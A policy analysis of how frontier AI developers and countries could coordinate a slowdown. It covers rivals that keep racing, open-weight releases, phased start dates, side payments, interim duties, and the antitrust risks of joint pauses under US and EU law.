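The best limit on research also changes when an outsider keeps racing. In Gan's earlier paper, a near-halt worked best for three developers, but that limit would let a foreign rival six months behind overtake them after about 13.6 months. If the leading country continues its usual safety research, the best steady pace that keeps it ahead is to use 2.5% of its computing power for capability research, and the risk is still 57%.

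The timing of the slowdown also matters. A ceiling on each month's risk slows development mostly towards the end, when models are most dangerous. In one of Gan's simulations, such a ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own models from 75% to 65%, but raises the total risk from 80% to 97% because the rival catches up then. A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the total risk to 29% even if the rival keeps racing, close to the 27% when both countries pause.

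The outsider's absence looks almost harmless in that comparison because the simulations make a large assumption, that the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists also ends the danger from its rival's AI. If the rival's AI remains dangerous until the rival has finished too, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. A lead therefore makes an outsider tolerable only if the leader can use it to protect people from the outsider's AI.

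#### Open-weight models and smaller countries

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Once people have copied a dangerous model, no later agreement can recall it, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, classes such a release as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

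If open-weight developers are six months behind the members, everyone will have access to something like the members' current models in about six months, whether or not the members pause. Members can use that time to fix weaknesses in software or improve defenses against biological attacks.

Barnett thinks countries could manage a few holdout states through diplomatic and economic pressure or the threat of force, but not if those states had enough unsupervised chips. The number they would need keeps falling. He cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 27,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 chips three years from now, with the same training time. A country with too few chips to matter when the others sign may later have enough, so members would need to reconsider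 the outsiders at every review.

### Unequal positions

A pause that begins on the same day for everyone leaves the leader in front, and a developer that expected to catch up within a year would give up that chance. This may suit the leader very well, which is one reason people distrust proposals from leading companies. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, for example, charges in its title that Dario Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

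The same duty can also burden small companies more than large ones. A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but 5% at one with $100 million. The revenue thresholds in California and New York spare small companies, but revenue measures a company's ability to pay and doesn't show how dangerous its models are.

#### Phased dates

Negotiators could give weaker parties more time, as the Montreal Protocol did for developing countries, or introduce cheap duties first and expensive ones later. They could also do both. American states are already doing something like this without coordinating. California and New York require frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. The delay gives auditors time to hire staff and smaller developers time to put their records in order.

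Phasing works less well for a limit on research, because a follower that starts later can use the extra time to catch up. The leader would then face the exposure that a common date was supposed to remove. The pause might also become harder to sustain, because equal rivals have more trouble trusting each other in Gan's model. Two equally capable countries in the model can sustain a pause until month 12.4 if secretly gaining 12 months' worth of normal progress would be decisive, but they can't begin one if six months' worth would be enough.

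#### Side payments

The parties could instead start together and compensate whoever loses most. Suppose an agreement would be worth $100 million to the leader but would cost a smaller rival $20 million. If the leader pays the rival $50 million, the leader still gains $50 million and the rival gains $30 million. Countries could also offer compensation in the form of chips, access to models or help with safety research.

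Gan's results suggest that how long a pause can hold depends heavily on the weaker country's expected share of control over AI. In the main example, each country expects half of the control if they race. If the leader instead expects 60%, the weaker country gains less from avoiding the race, and the pause can hold only until month 2.9. Compensation that stops if the weaker country cheats would give it more reason to comply.

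But the weaker party has an incentive to exaggerate its losses, and payments between companies are legally risky. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a drug company may break competition law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper version of its medicine. A frontier developer that paid another to postpone a model would raise the same suspicion, so it would be safer for the payments to come from a government fund.

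For audits and published frameworks, extra time and financial help for small companies seem sensible, because the leaders lose little if small companies start late. For limits on research, the same start date for all companies, with compensation, is probably better, since extra time could change who is ahead.

### Delay and weaker rules

An agreement that needs everyone's consent may come late and require very little. Suppose five developers would accept at most eight, six, six, four and one weeks of outside testing. If all five must agree on the same period, it will be one week, or five weeks of testing in total. If four go ahead without the fifth, they can agree on four weeks each, or 16 in total. But the fifth developer's models then get no testing, and the others may insist on a shorter period if a rival is free to ignore it.

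Waiting also allows changes that no agreement can undo. Barnett points out that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and large data centers hold most of the existing stock, weighted by performance. This concentration would make an agreement easier to enforce now than if chips spread more widely, and researchers cannot unlearn a more efficient training method. Barnett also warns that governments may not recognize the point of no return when they reach it. A government that waits for a better agreement could therefore lose the means to enforce any.

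A weak rule can still be worth having if the parties strengthen it later, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did. It is riskier if governments treat it as proof that they have solved the problem.

#### Moving first to show that a measure works

When a developer adopts a measure early, others learn what it costs and what goes wrong without having to try it first. OpenAI now writes a safety case before starting any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Sam Altman hopes other companies will build on the practice and develop their own versions, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

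Early movers may also be more persuasive when they ask for a law. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned their own voluntary pauses while calling for stricter rules, as Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. But opponents can cite the same pauses, and a legislator may wonder why a law is necessary if companies already pause when they need to.

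Some measures, such as longer outside testing, put a developer at a greater disadvantage if its rivals don't follow. A developer could also try one of these for a fixed period and say what its rivals must do for it to continue the measure. That would limit its losses and give everyone a real trial to study. It would not work for a long pause in research, because the developer could lose its lead before anyone learned much from the trial.

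#### Duties before the date

Announcing a date can make matters worse for a while. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and a developer expecting a limit on training might rush to start its largest run the week before. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires countries that have signed a treaty to avoid defeating its purpose before it takes effect. Companies that sign a voluntary agreement have no such duty unless they write one into it.

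Interim duties could reduce the rush before the start date. From the day they signed, parties might report purchases of advanced chips, keep records of large training runs and admit evaluators. They could also promise not to start a run larger than any they had already completed. The first three duties would barely slow a developer down, so a party would lose little by starting before its rivals. The promise about training runs would slow developers more and might itself need a common date.

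Reporting chip purchases would be useful even if the main date slipped. Barnett thinks it is much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find chips that companies have already sold, so each month without reporting leaves more chips to find later.

### Competition law

Competitors that agree to slow down together can break the law even if they do it for safety. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI). They want to represent other subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's September essay, and that slower progress would make the subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, as an early stage of the agreement. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its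 own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

#### When a slowdown is illegal

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some agreements without considering any justification, including simple agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause this way, because the companies would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

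Safety may not be a defense even if the court weighs the benefits. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineering association defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap work could endanger the public. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for consumers. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

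A company that pauses by itself has made no agreement and has little to fear from section 1. The legal risk increases when companies promise to notify one another, admit inspectors and punish anyone who breaks the rules. These promises would make a common date credible, but a plaintiff could use each of them to prove that an agreement existed.

European law raises the same problem more explicitly. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, including ones that limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. The case shows that an agreement about the quality of technology can be illegal even if it sets no prices.

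Article 101 allows an exception when an agreement brings technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must also be necessary and must not eliminate competition. AI companies could argue that preventing a disaster benefits consumers, but they would have to show that a joint slowdown was necessary to prevent it. Amodei wants an American waiver that would let developers coordinate, but "Europe has nobody to ask", according to the summary of Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Companies there must generally judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies for an exception, although the Commission can offer informal guidance.

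#### Safety standards and limits on output

Competitors often write technical standards together. A safety standard describes how a company must make or test its product, and leaves the company free to decide how much to produce and when to sell it. A limit on output takes one of those decisions away. The same distinction applies to AI, although some measures fall in between:

- Sharing technical warnings is the safest. Developers might tell one another about a new way to make models misbehave, or about an attempted theft of weights.
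- A common testing method is usually defensible if any developer can use it and companies don't design it to shut out a rival.
- A minimum testing period is less certain. It delays every release, but each company still chooses when to finish its model and submit it.
- A shared release date, a cap on training or an agreed pace of research is the most dangerous, because it directly limits competition.

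Cybersecurity offers a partial precedent. In 2014 American regulators said companies could usually share technical information about threats without breaking competition law. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this policy doesn't settle whether AI developers may coordinate their pace or release timing. Regulators could issue similar guidance for AI, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

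Current and former officials mostly doubt that the companies need an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use the two to keep rivals out. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, argued that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse.

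Altman doesn't think companies should wait for an antitrust exemption either. In mid-September he wrote that OpenAI did not need one, or new legislation, "to begin the work of providing this confidence", the Free Press Journal reported. He meant public confidence that AI companies would act responsibly, and he gave independent auditors as an example. OpenAI can hire auditors and write safety cases without any agreement with its competitors, so he is surely right about those measures. But his statement doesn't show that the companies could lawfully agree to slow down together.

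OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, those talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow development. Two US senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The exemption would make it safer for companies to exchange warnings, but it would not cover a common limit on research.

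#### When a government sets the rule

A law reduces the antitrust risk because companies that obey it are not conspiring with one another. Felstead argues that most of the antitrust problem would disappear if Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain level of danger. The companies can also ask for such a law together, because American courts have long protected joint requests to the government, even when the resulting law would restrict competition. *Pacing the Frontier* was addressed to the government.

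Official encouragement protects companies much less than a law does. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that government officials had known of it and tacitly approved. European courts likewise ask whether the law left companies any choice. The White House Accord is voluntary, so President Trump's approval probably wouldn't protect its signatories if they also agreed to limit the pace of their research. Hiring auditors by the same date carries far less risk, because each company can still develop and release its models as fast as it likes.
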